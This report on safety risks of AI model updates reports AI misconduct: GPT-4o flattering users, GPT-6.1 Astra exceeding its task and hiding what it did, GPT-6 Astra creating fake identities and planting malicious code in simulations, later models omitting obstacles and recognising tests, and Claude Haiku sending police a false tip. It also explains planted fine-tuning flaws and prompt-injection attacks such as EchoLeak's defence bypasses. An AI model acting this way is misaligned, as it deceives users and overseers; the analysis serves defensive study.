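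The matrix $A$ in the proof depends on the training data and the step size. The proof therefore shows that for each update there is a model that fails after it, but not that a single model fails after every update. Someone planting a hidden flaw would not normally know what data a customer will use, so the practical threat depends on whether many different updates can trigger the same flaw.

### Models built to fail

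Bakman and colleagues made fragile versions of two open-weight chat models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. They trained each model to behave well as it stood but badly after one simulated training step on 32 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests.

The experiments covered honesty, privacy and refusal of harmful requests. For honesty, the bad behaviour was giving wrong answers to trivia questions. For privacy, it was revealing facts about invented authors that the model was supposed to have forgotten. The table shows the fragile models' scores before and after one real training step of size 0.0001 on various harmless datasets, including Dolly, another collection of instructions.

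| Model and test | Before | Same Alpaca data | Other Alpaca data | Dolly | Maths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama: safe answers on AdvBench | 95.4% | 8.5% | 9.4% | 22.3% | 92.3% |
| Llama: correct trivia answers | 54.9% | 6.2% | 8.1% | 52.6% | 54.9% |
| Llama: private facts recovered | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral: safe answers on AdvBench | 94.8% | 4.4% | 23.2% | 8.0% | 85.3% |
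| Mistral: correct trivia answers | 61.4% | 12.6% | 14.1% | 18.5% | 52.8% |
| Mistral: private facts recovered | 0% | 100% | 100% | 17.5% | 0% |

The ordinary versions changed much less after the same updates. Llama's share of safe answers on AdvBench started at 97.5% and never fell below 97.3%. Mistral's fell from 85.2% to 78.6% at worst. The fragile models built for the privacy test kept most of their knowledge of real authors and world facts, so a general breakdown does not explain the leaks.

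A single flaw therefore responded to several kinds of data, though maths questions rarely triggered it. But maths data had a large effect when Bakman and colleagues built a fragile Llama for an update step ten times larger. One step on that data raised the average harmfulness of the model's answers on AdvBench from 1.03 to 4.85, on a scale from 1 to 5, while the ordinary Llama stayed close to 1.

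The builder does not need to know the exact step size either. The fragile Llama built for a step of 0.0001 failed at all ten sizes tested between 0.0001 and 0.001. But the method did not work for a step of 0.00001, because the resulting Llama gave safe answers to only 54% of AdvBench before any update, and an ordinary test would have caught it. The reason may be that, as in the invented example, a smaller step needs a more extreme hidden weight to produce the same change.

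Further harmless training did not repair the fragile Llama. Its share of safe answers on AdvBench was 8.5% after one step, 2.7% after ten and 18.5% after 200. When the training used Alpaca instructions that the model's builders had not used, the share reached 31.7% after 200 steps, still far below the original 95.4%.

Bakman and colleagues also conclude that larger models can hide more bad behaviour, but their experiment varied only the size of a LoRA add-on to a single Llama model with 3 billion weights. They trained the model to produce random strings of text with a probability of at most 10% before an update and at least 90% after it. The number of strings it could hide grew roughly in line with the size of the add-on. This supports the theorem's link between hidden behaviour and the number of trainable weights, but it is only indirect evidence about larger models.

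### What the proof means for ordinary models

Bakman and colleagues trained their models to be fragile, and they leave open whether such extreme fragility ever arises by accident. Their ordinary models are some evidence that it is uncommon, and when other researchers found that ordinary fine-tuning made models refuse less, it had generally taken much more than a single training step. Still, ordinary models may not be much less fragile. Springer and colleagues cite an experiment in which refusals by Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo dropped sharply within five steps of training on standard instructions.

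The theorem rules out a guarantee, but if fragile models are rare, good test results still make it more likely that a model will be safe after a small update. How much the results help depends partly on who built the model. A company that downloads a model from a stranger has more reason to worry about a planted flaw than a developer who supervised the whole training process. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues independently showed in *Watch your steps* (2025) that planted behaviour can stay dormant in a downloaded model until the user fine-tunes it on harmless data.

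The experiments also differ from the proof, in which the safe and the fragile model give identical answers. The real fragile models already behaved somewhat differently from the originals before the update. On the Aegis 2.0 requests, the fragile Llama gave 92.9% safe answers and the ordinary one 97.0%. On AdvBench, the fragile Mistral looked safer than the ordinary one, with 94.8% against 85.2%. A sufficiently broad test might therefore expose a fragile model. Bakman and colleagues reply that the model's builder could add the questions from any fixed benchmark to its training data. That would not work for questions that testers keep secret, although the fragile models scored well on AdvBench and HarmfulQA, which were not in their training data.

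### Tests and inspections that escape the proof

The simplest escape is to test the model again after each update, as Gloaguen and colleagues recommend.

Testers can also try some updates before release and test the updated model, but their findings will depend on which updates they try. A trial step of 0.0001 on maths questions would have left the fragile Llama with 92.3% safe answers on AdvBench, while a step on 32 everyday instructions would have revealed the fragility.

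The proof also does not apply to tests that inspect the weights. In the invented example, anyone who can read $c$ can tell the two models apart. But a real model has billions of weights, and nobody knows in advance which ones to read. Springer and colleagues tried a more practical check, a score for how much fine-tuning has moved the weights in directions that matter for safety. When they updated all the weights, the score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the harmless ones. When they used LoRA, the score had no clear relation to the harm.

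Even complete access to a model may not be enough to reveal hidden behaviour. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for certain special types of model, a malicious trainer can hide behaviour that no efficient test will find, even one that uses all the weights and training data. According to *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026), the proof covers one construction and assumes that a certain mathematical problem is hard to solve. The trigger for the hidden behaviour is also a secret input, not an update. The result is a reason not to treat inspection as a guarantee of safety, but it does not show that inspecting a language model is useless.

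### Limiting the update

A developer can also restrict how far training may move the weights. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) calculate an interval for each weight. Every combination of weights inside these intervals meets a chosen requirement, such as 90% accuracy on the original task. Training then proceeds as usual, except that any weight that leaves its interval is reset to the nearest endpoint. The guarantee holds for any training data and any training method.

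In the invented example with $c$ fixed at 10, keeping $b$ between −0.04 and 0.04 would limit the change in the score to 0.4. The score would stay at or below −0.1, so the model would still refuse. Calculating this interval requires knowing $c$, so the method does not contradict the theorem about black-box tests. The limit applies throughout training, so it holds even if later steps start to change the sensitive weights, as Springer and colleagues showed they can.

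The method finds the intervals by working through the network layer by layer and calculating the lowest and highest values that any permitted weights could produce. It widens the intervals as far as it can while the worst case still meets the requirement. The requirement is checked on a sample of data, so the method also needs a margin for error. Under the formula Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use, a developer with 1,000 test examples must certify about 93.9% accuracy on the sample to be 95% confident of 90% accuracy overall.

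The guarantee can make the model much worse at learning. In one experiment, a small network learned to recognise one pair of handwritten digits, then reached only 20% accuracy on a second pair when it had to learn them within its intervals. Accuracy rose to as much as 73% when the researchers used data from the new task to decide which weights to leave free, but a developer who releases a model to many customers will rarely have such data. The increase in computing time, from 16 seconds for ordinary training to 43, was a smaller drawback.

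The method is harder to apply to large models because the calculated ranges become looser with every layer. The intervals for the early layers may have to be so narrow that those layers can hardly learn. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used language models in their experiments, but they froze the models and updated only a simple classifier on top, which detected hate speech or judged whether a text was positive or negative. They did not try to preserve a chatbot's refusals.

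Their guarantee also concerns average accuracy on the original task, whereas Bakman and colleagues define an aligned model as one that never gives a forbidden answer. A certified accuracy of 99% would still allow one wrong decision in a hundred, and an attacker who can make many attempts will look for those cases.

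## Updates by the developer: GPT-4o in April 2025 and GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026

A company that fine-tunes a model knows that the model has changed, but when a developer updates a model it hosts, users get the new version under the old name, sometimes without notice. Within about a year, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT.

The April 2025 update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that its answers pleased users at the expense of honesty or usefulness. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

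### How GPT-4o became a flatterer

The second and longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company trains an update. Staff first fine-tune the model on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals might score whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal shapes the model's behaviour.

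The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company gave too much weight to short-term feedback.

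Changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together, as an invented example shows. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, while user feedback scores the candid answer at 0.5 and the flattering one at 0.9. The total score is a weighted average, and the main signal starts with a weight of 0.8. Three changes each reduce that weight by 0.1.

| Changes made | Weight of main signal | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
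| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| One | 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Two | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Three | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

When each of the three changes is tested alone, training still favours candid answers over flattering ones, but when all three are combined, it starts to favour flattery. A developer therefore has to test the combined model for flattery. OpenAI did test the combined model, but its tests did not measure flattery.

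### The checks that GPT-4o passed

OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions in areas such as maths, coding and chat, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company studies how they react.

The A/B test shared a weakness with the training because it relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences between answers. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up, training on those ratings makes the model more flattering, and a test that counts them scores the change as an improvement. The two accounts don't explicitly make this connection, but it helps explain why the test results were so reassuring.

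The safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and answers to high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide and health. Praising a user's bad business plan involves neither a malicious user nor a request that the model should refuse. OpenAI also had tests for deception and hallucination (made-up facts), but used them more to track progress than to block a launch. It had no launch test for sycophancy, although its rules for model behaviour discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time.

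The best warning came from experienced staff, who spend time talking to each new model before launch. Some of them reported that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers, and it launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

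Re-testing after every change is therefore not enough by itself. OpenAI did re-test, and its new judgement was mistaken from the start.

### Five days in use

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon noticed. Many shared screenshots of ChatGPT's fawning answers, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A user complaining in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quoted the line "You are divine and chosen". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode treats the endorsement of harmful ideas as part of the problem, which suggests that the update was more than an embarrassment.

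OpenAI watched early use for two days and had decided by Sunday that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took around 24 hours.

OpenAI could respond this quickly because it ran the model on its own servers. The fault was also unusually easy to notice, since absurd praise is obvious in a screenshot and easy to share. A model that gave slightly worse medical advice to one user in ten thousand could have stayed in service for months. A rollback also doesn't help anyone who has already acted on bad encouragement. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even in a few days the update reached far more people than the small group in the A/B test.

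People had also changed how they used the model. OpenAI wrote that users had started to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. Flattery does more damage when a user is deciding whether to leave a marriage than when they are formatting a spreadsheet, so the same degree of sycophancy would probably have done less harm in 2024.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, hallucination, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was an expert's impression and A/B test results looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy and to announce small updates.

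### GPT-6.1 Astra, stopped before release

Seventeen months later, OpenAI cancelled an update, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of the model's behaviour. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had come out in early September 2026, and the update was due in October. OpenAI expected it to be much better at handling tasks without human help. On 28 September, the company confirmed that it would not release the model. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model had fallen short on safety.

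Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One measured whether the model stayed within what it was authorised to do, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the model used outside tools and services beyond its assignment without asking permission, and tried to hide what it had or had not done.

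Each fault makes the other worse. If an agent deletes the wrong files but reports that everything went to plan, nobody knows to restore them.

*OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) also quotes Jain on the trade-off between keeping a model within scope and "avoiding laziness" when a task becomes difficult. An agent has to get past some obstacles to be much use for long tasks, but if it never stops, it will also work around obstacles that somebody put there on purpose, such as a request for permission. Training for persistence could therefore make a model more capable and less safe in the same update. Jain was speaking about safety work in general, so this explanation of the GPT-6.1 results is plausible but not established.

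| | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fault | Sycophancy | Deception and acting beyond the task |
| Test for that fault | None in the launch review | Evaluations of both |
| Warning before release | Some expert testers felt uneasy | Worse results than its predecessor |
| Evidence in favour | Good offline tests and user ratings | Expected gains in independent work |
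| Who decided | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Outcome | Released, then withdrawn within days | Not released |

The main difference between the two cases is that in 2026 OpenAI had measured the fault that mattered. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports tests of GPT-6.1's predecessor, lists evaluations of whether the model obeys restrictions, respects warnings, and avoids deceiving users about its code or about a broken search tool. In 2025, OpenAI would mainly have used a bad result on deception to track overall progress. The decision on GPT-6.1 fits the promise OpenAI made after GPT-4o.

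GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that a new version can be less safe than the old one even when its developer expects it to perform better. It was never released to the public, so it is not a case of a released model becoming unacceptable. It also suggests that developers sometimes find such problems in time.

### Who could say no

OpenAI made both decisions. In 2025, expert testers voiced doubts, but OpenAI launched the update anyway. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, argues that the 2026 decision was right but that a private company should not have been the one to make it. Companies are under commercial pressure to release their models. The best model on the market is worth a lot of money, and some users responded to the cancellation by promising to switch to Anthropic. A competitor might have released a similar model anyway. Jackson wants governments to be able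 to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

OpenAI gave up a major launch a day before its annual developer conference, which is evidence that commercial pressure did not determine this decision. It is weaker evidence about the next one, when the results may be closer to the limit of what is acceptable or the company may be further behind its competitors.

GPT-6.1 Astra could have been better than its predecessor and still unsafe. Jackson cites tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which the already released GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it created fake identities to deceive developers and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. The model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team,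 still found the behaviour concerning because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it also attacked targets it had described as real.

A developer who compares each version only with the one before can miss a slow decline. If each update were allowed to be 5% more deceptive than the last, the tenth could be 63% more deceptive than the original, and no single comparison would look alarming. A fixed limit on deception avoids this problem if the tests stay equally hard.

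OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model as GPT-6.1 Astra. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. This resembles one of the faults that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, though presumably in a milder form. OpenAI therefore does not cancel a release over every regression, and must judge how large a regression is acceptable.

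Mowshowitz argues that the similar scores could hide a decline. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and a model that knows this may behave better than it would in use. The argument is reasonable, but signs of awareness don't show how much a model's behaviour would differ outside the test.

### Grok's instructions in July 2025

An update can change a system's behaviour without changing the model's weights. In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI blamed a change to software upstream of the model, which had restored outdated instructions. These included not being afraid to offend politically correct people and reflecting the tone of the post Grok was answering, so its replies to extremist posts could be extremist too.

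The instructions stayed in force for about 16 hours. xAI experimented with different parts of them to find the lines responsible, then removed those lines. It said the underlying language model played no part in the change. xAI also withdrew a published instruction, added days earlier, that Grok should not shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

Grok is an example of why a safety judgement has to cover the deployed system. Zhao's cryptographic fingerprint, which shows whether a file is the one that testers used, would still have matched if it covered only the weights. Even a perfectly accurate general test of the weights could have missed the problem, which came from a particular combination of instructions and posts.

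Developers benefit from the same flexibility. OpenAI first tried to fix GPT-4o by changing its instructions, which it could do before it began to replace the model. But developers can easily assume that a change that takes minutes to make is too small to test. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI concluded that no launch is small.

### When an update breaks a safeguard

An update can weaken one safeguard while the others continue to work. Before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, tested several variants of the model, including one without the separate classifiers that screen for biological misuse. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version of that variant rarely refused requests from a set about evading biosecurity screening. Earlier models that SecureBio had tested in the same way, including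 GPT-6 Astra, had not behaved like this.

SecureBio got access on 26 October and reported preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI then supplied a new variant that refused every request in the set. Variants with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault would not necessarily have let the public get answers to these requests. It would have left the classifiers to block requests that the model itself had previously also refused. A test of the complete system would have missed the fault, which appeared only when the model was tested without the classifiers.

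The classifiers can fail too. Some of them work from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model uses to represent text. A developer trains such a classifier on embeddings from one version of the model, and it learns which regions of the embedding space tend to contain harmful requests. After an update, the same request may have a different embedding, so the unchanged classifier may misjudge it.

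*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) tested how much of this embedding drift it takes to make the classifier fail. It measured performance by ROC-AUC, the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A shift of 0.02 reduced the ROC-AUC from 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. A shift of that size turns an embedding of length 1 by only about one degree.

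At 50%, the classifier does no better than chance. If a developer blocked the 5% of requests with the highest scores, it would stop only about 5% of the harmful ones. Yet the classifier's average confidence fell by only 14%, and it made 72% of its errors with high confidence. A developer who relied on falling confidence as a warning could easily have missed the failure.

The test is artificial because the researchers shifted the embeddings by calculation instead of updating a model as a developer would. A real update might move the embeddings further, but it would probably move similar texts in similar directions. The direction matters. Suppose a classifier scores each text by a weighted sum, and an update adds the same amount to every embedding. All the scores then rise or fall together, so their order and the ROC-AUC stay the same. The classifier could still fail in practice, because its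 fixed threshold for blocking would now be in the wrong place.

For example, a classifier might block every request that scores above 0.50. If an update lowers all scores by 0.02, a harmful request that used to score 0.51 gets through, even though the classifier still ranks it above the same harmless requests. The developer could fix this by lowering the threshold to 0.48, but no change of threshold would help if the update had made the ranking random.

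The study therefore shows that a small shift can break a classifier of this kind, but it does not establish how often real updates do so. Classifiers that read the text itself do not have this problem. A developer can also retrain an embedding classifier for each new version, or at least test it on a set of known harmful and harmless requests before releasing the update. This test would take little work, since the set already exists from the original training. The same test applies when a developer updates the classifiers themselves, as Anthropic did in 2026 with those around its model Claude Fable 5.

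### Linking a test to the system in use

An audit of 13 AI providers, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, found that none of them let outsiders link a published safety evaluation to the system the provider was serving. A hospital that reads a good test result for a model therefore cannot confirm that the model its staff are using today is the one that was tested.

The finding means that outsiders could not have ruled out that one of the 13 had swapped in a less safe system, and would have had to take the provider's word that it had not. It does not mean that any of them had done so.

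Users can't tell from a model's name whether it has been updated. ChatGPT users saw the name GPT-4o before, during and after the sycophantic update. OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the update proactively, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes had too little detail. Dated version labels help, and *The User Is Always… a Genius!* identifies the faulty version by a label that ends in 2025-04-25. But a date on the model would not have revealed a change to its instructions, like the one made to Grok's.

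Version numbers can also be misleading. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September, and in October it published the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra. A customer who remembered only that "GPT-6.1" had failed its safety review could mistake Terra for the cancelled model.

OpenAI now documents some updates in much more detail than it did in April 2025. In October 2026 it published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a report on an update to two existing models, with sections on jailbreaks, prompt injection, mental health and honesty towards users. The report includes a deception test called Blocker Deception that the September card for GPT-6 Astra did not list. This helps anyone who wants to know what the developer tested, but it does not solve the problem the audit identified, because readers still have to match a report to the model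 in use.

The provider could publish a single fingerprint of the model's weights, instructions, tools and filters with the test results, then attach the current fingerprint to each answer so that outsiders could check whether the system had changed since testing. Outsiders would need some assurance that the fingerprint was genuine, since they cannot inspect the provider's servers. Even harmless corrections to the instructions would change the fingerprint, so the provider would have to say which changes left the old test results valid. Developers need to make the same judgement when they set the conditions under which a safety case lapses.

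### Predicting behaviour before release

GPT-4o's faults became obvious only when large numbers of people used it for their own purposes. If testing before release were more like real use, fewer updates would be released with unnoticed faults. In July 2026, OpenAI presented a method with this aim, called deployment simulation.

The method replaces invented test questions with tasks from actual use. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI drew the tasks from internal traffic from its coding agent, Codex. The new model attempts the tasks in a simulation, and OpenAI uses the results to forecast how the model will misbehave in real use.

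OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Astra in realistic browsing and workplace settings. It found the model significantly less likely to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorised transactions or losing data, and significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. If these results carry over to real use, the new model was safer for such work, so more capable versions are not always more dangerous.

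Realistic tasks reflect changes in use better than a fixed benchmark does. A simulation built from recent ChatGPT conversations, for example, would have included the requests for personal advice that OpenAI had underestimated in 2025. Realistic tasks may also be harder for a model to recognise as a test, because they began as real work.

But a simulation reveals only the faults that somebody checks for. If OpenAI had replayed a million conversations with the new GPT-4o and checked the answers for bomb-making instructions, it would have learned nothing about flattery. The people who design the checks still need to suspect that something is wrong, as the expert testers did, and they need a way to act on that suspicion.

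In the UK institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models, which points in the opposite direction from OpenAI's result. Both findings can be true, because ordinary browsing and office tasks may seldom give a model a reason to attack an open-source project, whereas the institute tested what happens when an attack is an option. A forecast based on records of ordinary work is less informative about tasks that users will attempt only once a more capable model is available, because the records don't include those tasks.

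Simulations can also miss rare failures. If a model completes 50,000 independent simulated tasks without a particular kind of failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 17,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a model that handles a million similar tasks a day would fail about 60 times daily. A simulation of this size is very useful when that many failures are tolerable, such as careless edits that someone can undo. But if a harm must not happen even once, the developer would need far more simulated tasks, or a safeguard that works when the forecast is wrong.

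## Connecting a model to email, files and the web

A customer can change a model's security risks without changing its weights by connecting it to a mailbox, a shared drive or a web browser. The model then reads text from strangers and can act on it, often with the user's permissions.

*What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) explains how a scaffold connects a model to tools. The scaffold sends the model the user's request and a list of tools with a description of each. If the model needs a tool, it replies with a specially structured message. The scaffold then runs the tool and returns the result to the model without notifying the user, and this repeats until the model has an answer. The model works out how to use each tool from its description, so adding one requires no further training. It is therefore easy to add a tool without repeating any safety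 tests.

### What an attacker can reach

The table compares a chat-only assistant with one that runs on the same model but can also read mail and send data out.

| | Chat-only assistant | Assistant with mail, files and web access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose text it reads | The user's | The user's, and that of anyone who can send an email or publish a web page |
| Private data within reach | Whatever the user types or pastes | The mailbox, files and past conversations |
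| Ways to send data out | Few, if the answer only appears on the user's screen | Emails, web requests, shared files |
| Likely attacker | The user | A stranger, with the user as the victim |
| Worst likely result | A harmful answer | Stolen data, deleted files, messages sent in the user's name |

A good refusal rate gives little assurance here, for the reason in the fourth row. Developers train refusals mainly to stop users from getting harmful answers, but a stranger who hides instructions in an email may want something that the user could legitimately request. A finance director might ask the model to "find the latest figures for the merger" as part of normal work, while an outsider who hides the same request in an email is trying to steal those figures. A model that refuses every question about nerve agents might still follow the outsider's instruction.

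Models have trouble telling the user's instructions from outside material because both reach them as a single stream of text. Markers separate the parts, but Rescorla says they are not enough to prevent confusion. In 2025 a researcher found hidden instructions in 18 scientific papers, some of them telling any AI reviewer to give only positive reviews. It is unclear whether the instructions worked. Databases have a similar weakness, which programmers can deal with by checking that an input has the expected format. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that ordinary language has no such format to check. Rescorla concludes that nobody knows how to defend robustly against prompt injection, and that doing so may be infeasible with current language models.

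### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Willison (2025), a software developer, uses "lethal trifecta" to mean the combination of private data, text from an attacker and a way to send data out. He had already seen attacks that exploit this combination on a dozen products.

Suppose a law firm has an AI assistant that can read strangers' emails, open client files and send information outside the firm. A hidden instruction in one email can make it leak a client's file. Removing any one of the three abilities would prevent this. If the assistant couldn't open client files, it would have little to leak. If it read nothing from outside the firm, a stranger would have no way to instruct it. If it couldn't send anything out, a hidden instruction could still distort a summary, but the stranger would never receive the file. Someone who reviews each connection separately could reasonably approve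 all three and miss the danger of combining them.

It can be hard to spot how data could leave a system. In July 2026, *The Memory Heist* (Paul, 2026) demonstrated an attack on Anthropic's everyday Claude assistant, which stores a summary of each user's past conversations. Paul considered the memory system itself secure and asked what would happen when the assistant could also browse the web. In a conversation that looked innocuous, Claude sent Paul's full name, employer and answers to security questions to an outside server. Claude's tool for opening web pages was designed to be read-only, but opening a page sends a request to whoever runs the site, and the address in that request can contain data.

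The trifecta only describes theft. An agent that can delete files or make payments can do serious damage without sending out any secrets.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Microsoft's office software. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) reports that it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and could search a user's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. Only employees could ask Copilot questions, but anyone could put text where it might read it by emailing an employee.

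In January 2025 Aim Labs, Ravia's research group, found that one email could make Copilot leak confidential data. The flaw, listed as CVE-2025-32711, became known as EchoLeak. It was a "zero-click" flaw, meaning the victim did not have to click on anything. The victim only had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. Copilot could then leak anything in its context, including retrieved files and the conversation so far.

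Copilot had several defences, and the researchers got past all of them.

| Defence | Purpose | Why it failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier for prompt injection | Keep hidden instructions from reaching the model | The email read like a request to its human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| Link filter | Remove outside links from Copilot's answers | It missed less common ways of writing a link |
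| List of approved sites | Stop the chat page from loading images from unknown servers | An approved Microsoft service would fetch outside addresses on request |
| Source references | Show which documents an answer drew on | The email asked the reader not to mention it |

Copilot could not send emails by itself, but its chat window loaded images automatically. Copilot put the stolen data into an image's address, and the window sent the data out when it tried to load the image. A reviewer who checked only the list of Copilot's tools would have missed this.

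Several defences together can look stronger than they are. If three filters each stopped 90% of attacks independently, only one attack in 1,000 would get through. But Aim Labs tackled the defences one at a time, and each bypass kept working while the researchers moved on to the next, so the total difficulty was closer to the sum of the individual difficulties than to their product. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* mentions other tests in which layered protections failed when attackers targeted each filter in turn.

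Microsoft completed its fix in May 2025, about four months after the discovery. It made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips the less common links and embedded images from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to stop outside messages from reaching Copilot in some contexts. As far as Ravia knows, no setting available to a customer's administrators could have prevented the attack before the fix.

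There is no evidence that EchoLeak harmed anyone. Microsoft said that no attacker had gained access to sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users to the first-ever "zero-click" AI*. Microsoft was well placed to check, because the main version of the attack passed the data through one of its own services. EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers on a real product, although Reddy and Gujral call it a real-world exploit.

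A safety test of GPT-4 as a standalone chatbot would not have revealed EchoLeak, because the tester would have had no reason to check which web addresses a Teams service would fetch.

### Low success rates and cheap attempts

Better models reduce the success rate of prompt injection, as GPT-6 Astra did in OpenAI's tests, but some systems still fail often. In *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, Constantin (2026) reports that a researcher got Anthropic's coding agent to run an attacker's code up to 80% of the time by asking it to summarise a web page. Anthropic replied that the behaviour was working as designed. The 80% figure is the highest rate reached with one agent, so it does not describe browser agents in general.

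Attack success rates are hard to compare because they depend on how the testers count. Suppose testers make ten attempts in each of 100 situations, and ten of the 1,000 attempts succeed, each in a different situation. The success rate is 1% per attempt but 10% per situation. Success rates also depend on whether the testers use a fixed list of known attacks or revise an attack each time it fails, as a real attacker would.

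If $p$ is the chance that one attempt succeeds, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% | Almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

Spammers routinely make 10,000 attempts. An attacker doesn't need to succeed against a particular person, so they can send one email to each of 10,000 employees. At a success rate of 0.1%, about ten employees would be affected.

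Real attempts are not independent, which can help either side. A company that notices one malicious email can block all its copies. But the attacker can buy a subscription to the same assistant and rewrite the email until it works there, so the first email the victim receives may come after hundreds of test attempts.

A low rate of successful attacks can be acceptable to a user and still be a problem for the developer. Suppose an agent opens 200 web pages a day for each user, one page in 100,000 contains an attack, and 1% of those attacks succeed. The average user would experience one successful attack every 50,000 days, or about 137 years. If the agent had a million users, attackers would succeed about 20 times a day. These invented figures assume that attacks stay rare, but a popular agent with access to bank accounts would give criminals a reason to set up more malicious pages.

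### A false murder tip, with no attacker

Connected models can also do harm when nobody is attacking them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes unintended actions that Claude took on real websites. In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages.

On 18 July 2026 the model visited a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the fullest account. The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case", and claimed to recall someone matching the description near the street named on the page, though the page contained no description of the killer. It submitted the form with the name and contact fields empty.

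Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and nobody forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic discovered what had happened on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police in the second week of October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

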